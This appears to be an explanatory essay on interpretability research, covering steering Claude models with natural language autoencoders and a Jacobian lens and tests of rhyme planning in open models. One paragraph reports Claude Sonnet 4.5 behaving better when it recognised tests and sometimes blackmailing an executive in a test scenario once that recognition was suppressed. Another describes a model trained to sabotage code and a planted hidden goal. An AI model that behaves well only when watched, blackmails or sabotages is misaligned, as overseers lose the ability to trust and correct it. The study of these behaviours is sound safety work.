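In 2026, Anthropic's researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, using the tool from the hidden-goal investigation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a residual stream vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original accurately. The descriptions often include false details, but researchers can edit them. If $R$ is the model that turns text into vectors, and $z$ and $z'$ are the original and edited descriptions, the steering direction and the altered vector are

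$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = R(z') - R(z), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description at the newline of the carrot couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At a sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

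Their other steering experiment is more relevant to goals. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers found that the model represented the reward strongly at a single token, the closing bracket of the tag around the reward rule. They edited the description at that token so that even numbers brought a penalty, averaged the resulting direction over five descriptions, and added it at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times. This steering produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random vector did, and the model always answered with a number.

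The edit changed only "reward" to "penalty" and did not mention odd numbers, so it probably worked by changing how the model represented its situation. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, the steering might only have promoted the word "mouse". But the reward experiment changes what the model represents about the payoff, which is different from changing what it aims for. If even numbers carry a penalty, a model that seeks reward and a model that obeys the user will both answer with an odd number, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The researchers also note that the behaviour was brittle.

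*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a way to swap one word-like concept for another. The method, called the Jacobian lens, averages how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over a thousand prompts, token positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. It gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. Researchers can then swap the model's activity along two of these directions without changing the rest.

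One prompt gave a Claude model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Directions for "repeat" were active in the happy version, and directions for "switch" were active in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these directions, the model's choice reversed in both versions. The swap changed a strategy and not just a word, although the strategy covered only one move and the prompt had already named both options.

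The larger tests in the same work used factual questions. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also tried the same swap across different questions, such as replacing France with China when asking for the capital, the language or the continent. Consistency across questions matters for retargeting because an edited goal would have to affect everything the model does in pursuit of it. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked best for countries.

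These edits had no effect on some behaviour. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was working on a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Changing the representation a model uses for deliberate reasoning can therefore leave its well-practised behaviour unchanged.

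Anthropic has also used steering to check whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's team subtracted a direction for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a similar result in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive. Sonnet 4.5 normally never does so, but it sometimes did after researchers switched off patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". In both cases, removing the model's recognition of a test revealed a different disposition, but the researchers did not locate the disposition itself.

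The same July 2026 account is Anthropic's most recent detailed statement bearing on goals. In it, Anthropic claims only to have caught Claude "pursuing a hidden goal that we planted during training". In a model trained to sabotage code, for example, the lens showed "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests. Anthropic also reports a way to shape such representations through training. Researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. Its dishonest behaviour on their tests then fell, even without an interruption, and representations of "honest" and "integrity" became active during the tasks. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

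This is probably the closest Anthropic has come to giving a newer model a value and then locating it inside the model. But Anthropic used training to instill the value, so this is not retargeting in Wentworth's sense. The lens can also find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Anthropic does not know what determines which concepts become active. Whatever determines this may be a better candidate for the model's goal than the concepts themselves.

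## Tests of rhyme planning in open models (2026)

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the couplet experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or the transcoder it trained on the model. Researchers elsewhere have looked for the same kind of planning in open models (those whose weights anyone can download), mainly Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

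In an early test, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters (learned weights), improvises on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Four studies followed in 2026, and they seem at first to contradict each other. One concluded that planning is universal in language models, while another found no effect of the newline on the rhyme.

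### Steering towards a different rhyme

In January, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Transcoders are expensive to train, so they steered with average activation differences instead. For each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they collected 85 opening lines that end in that sound. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{s}$ is the average residual stream vector at one layer and one token over the lines ending in sound $s$, steering from $s$ towards another sound $t$ means

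$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 1.5\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{t} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{s}\right)$$

at that token only. On the last word of the first line, this worked in every model. Apart from the weakest rhymers, the models ended the second line on the new sound about as often as they normally managed to rhyme. At the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Claude, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

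The last-word result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because even a model that improvises must use the sound of the first line to choose a rhyme. Altering the model's representation of that sound will make it rhyme with the altered sound, even if it has no plan. The words before the rhyme are therefore better evidence of planning.

Steering towards a particular word, as Anthropic did with "green", was also much less effective than steering towards a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "light" or "night", they could change the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

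### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the final word from the models' couplets, then having the models complete their second lines again. After a line ending in "wing", for example, Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it had written "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a fairly natural guess even without the first line. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. They restored the new sound in steered lines at similar rates, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

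In April, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about couplets in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen works at Anthropic and also worked on the Claude study, so hostility to that study is unlikely to explain the result. They used public transcoders to study five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they set the features for that line's rhyme sound to −3 times their usual activity and raised the features for another sound to 7 times their activity in another poem.

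The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain, but they did not fit the new rhyme any better. With the steering still on, the model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original words as from those it wrote under steering.

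Their attribution graphs suggest that this is because the model writes most of the second line with little planning. They also suggest that, near the end of that line, features for the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This is close to the improvisation that Anthropic's team originally expected to find in Claude.

I would put part of the disagreement down to the tests.

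Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, which gave the model another strong source for the rhyme and may have hidden a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test could detect weaker preparation. But they deleted only the last word, so a model that selected "night" while writing "in the" would also pass.

Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of such short-range preparation. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific rhyme word were active slightly early and seemed to set up a phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers used these features to steer ordinary stories, at most 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had wording adapted to it. The two studies are compatible if open models often prepare for a rhyme over the last few words but rarely plan a whole line around it.

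### The last word or the newline

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) examined where language models represent the upcoming rhyme, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity. Their probes computed $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$, a probability for each possible rhyme word given the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one position.

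The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets, probes at the newline did much better. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly outperformed probes at the next position. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

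A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The newline comes just after the word to be rhymed with, so it may pick up that word's sound even if no later step depends on it. Ma and Rui tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. They paired first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the vectors at one position from the second run into the first. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

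| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word's effect dropped sharply around layer 30, while the newline's effect rose and peaked at 63% at layer 33. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. They recorded what these heads would send to the newline if only the last word were different, and inserted that into an otherwise normal run. This switched 57% of the lines, about 90% of the peak effect, while random sets of heads had no effect.

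The small number of components supports the idea that a plan can be localised. But the patching used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads the newline in normal use or only responds when someone inserts a different rhyme there.

Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to either the newline or the last word, and in both cases the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed when they blocked both positions, and it prepared for the rhyme best when they blocked neither. The model therefore seems to use both positions but to need only one of them to rhyme and plan well. Replacing the rhyme at the newline can redirect the line, but erasing it there would not remove the plan, because the model could still use the last word.

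### The newline in smaller models

The most negative result came in September, when *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method of suppressing one rhyme and injecting another in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public CLTs. An earlier Jacopin paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had described results from small models as consistent with those from Claude. The September paper corrects this description because the intervention had worked at the final token before the rhyme word, where it can directly influence the next word, and not at the newline.

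Steering at the newline took effect immediately and then faded. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends on the original rhyme. With all lines counted, steering raised the number ending in the new rhyme sound from 21 to 38. When Jacopin excluded lines where the injected word had appeared before the end, steering lowered the count from 20 to 4.

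These failures might only mean that Jacopin had steered with the wrong features, so the final test used patching, which does not require features. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced the newline's entire state at every layer with its state from a poem that was identical up to that point except for the word to be rhymed with. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rhyme-change rate of 1.4%. The newline states from the two poems differed, so the newline carried information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

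Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", for three reasons. The models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Jacopin's estimate. Their transcoders have ten to two thousand times fewer features. Anthropic's team found its features by tracing back from a finished line, whereas Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features may be well suited to producing a word immediately but poorly suited to planning for it. The patching test avoids the problems with transcoders and feature search, but only for Gemma 2 2B, because the other models did not rhyme reliably enough.

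Model size alone cannot explain the difference between models. Steering at the newline works in Gemma2 9B, while patching there does almost nothing in a Llama model nearly eight times as large. Some difference in architecture or training must also matter, but Ma and Rui say they do not know what it is.

### Why a readable signal may not matter

Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating different kinds of evidence as equivalent. Probing shows only that information is present. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting this way takes no planning. They also trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes worked fairly well for some models, but when they replaced the activity at the last prompt token with activity from another story,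 the other story's animal appeared in under 10% of cases. Some of the information may have been at other tokens, but the information the probes read did not determine which animal the model introduced.

Steering shows that a signal can change the output, but not that the model normally depends on it. Later layers respond to a strong push along a direction whether or not the model would have produced that push itself. Patching is a better test because it inserts a state that the model produced on another prompt, at its natural strength. Reliance is still easiest to establish by also removing the signal and checking whether another position takes over, as in the attention experiment on Gemma3 27B. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) similarly distinguishes between representing a future option, computing it and using it to choose.

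Anthropic's evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes mainly from steering, often at many times a feature's usual activity. The open-model results do not overturn this evidence, since Gemma-3-27B shows that a model can plan a rhyme at the newline. But they make it less safe to assume that Haiku depends on the steered features at their normal strength. Patching Haiku's newline activations between two matched couplets would be a useful check, though only Anthropic could do it.

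### Planning outside rhyme

The clearest planning in open models is over very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an", as in Olah's astronomer example, by giving Qwen3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is" and helped produce "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely. Strengthening them corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed on their own.

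Similar planning appeared when a model had to choose "is" or "are" before a number. Small models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the planned noun's features produced the matching measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Similar interventions on Spanish articles had little effect, apparently because few planning features were active.

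Maar and colleagues found a comparable effect in question answering. At the end of a question, they steered the models from one answer towards another, such as from "eye" to "heart", and all 23 models shifted towards both the new noun and its matching article. In a smaller test, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they supplied "is" instead of steering, it never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. This was one of their most successful prompts, and the effect was much weaker on average.

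Both teams found that planning for rhymes and planning for these short answers use different circuits, so someone who learned to edit one kind of plan would have to start again with the other. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models acquire planning piecemeal, where it reduces training errors enough to be worthwhile. In ordinary pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own text, may create more pressure to plan.

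Evidence of longer plans is much weaker. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues studied 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story world. Probes predicted these types better than base rates at least four events ahead, but their advantage over predictors given just the text was limited to the next event. The longer-range signal may therefore reflect what the story so far makes likely rather than a separate plan.

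Jung and colleagues also steered one of the models, OLMo, throughout its stories along their probe's direction for social events. At a moderately high strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points or lowered it by 24, depending on the sign. The same method failed in Gemma, even though its upcoming events were the easiest to predict. Steering with either sign reduced the share of social events, and at higher strengths much of the text broke down.
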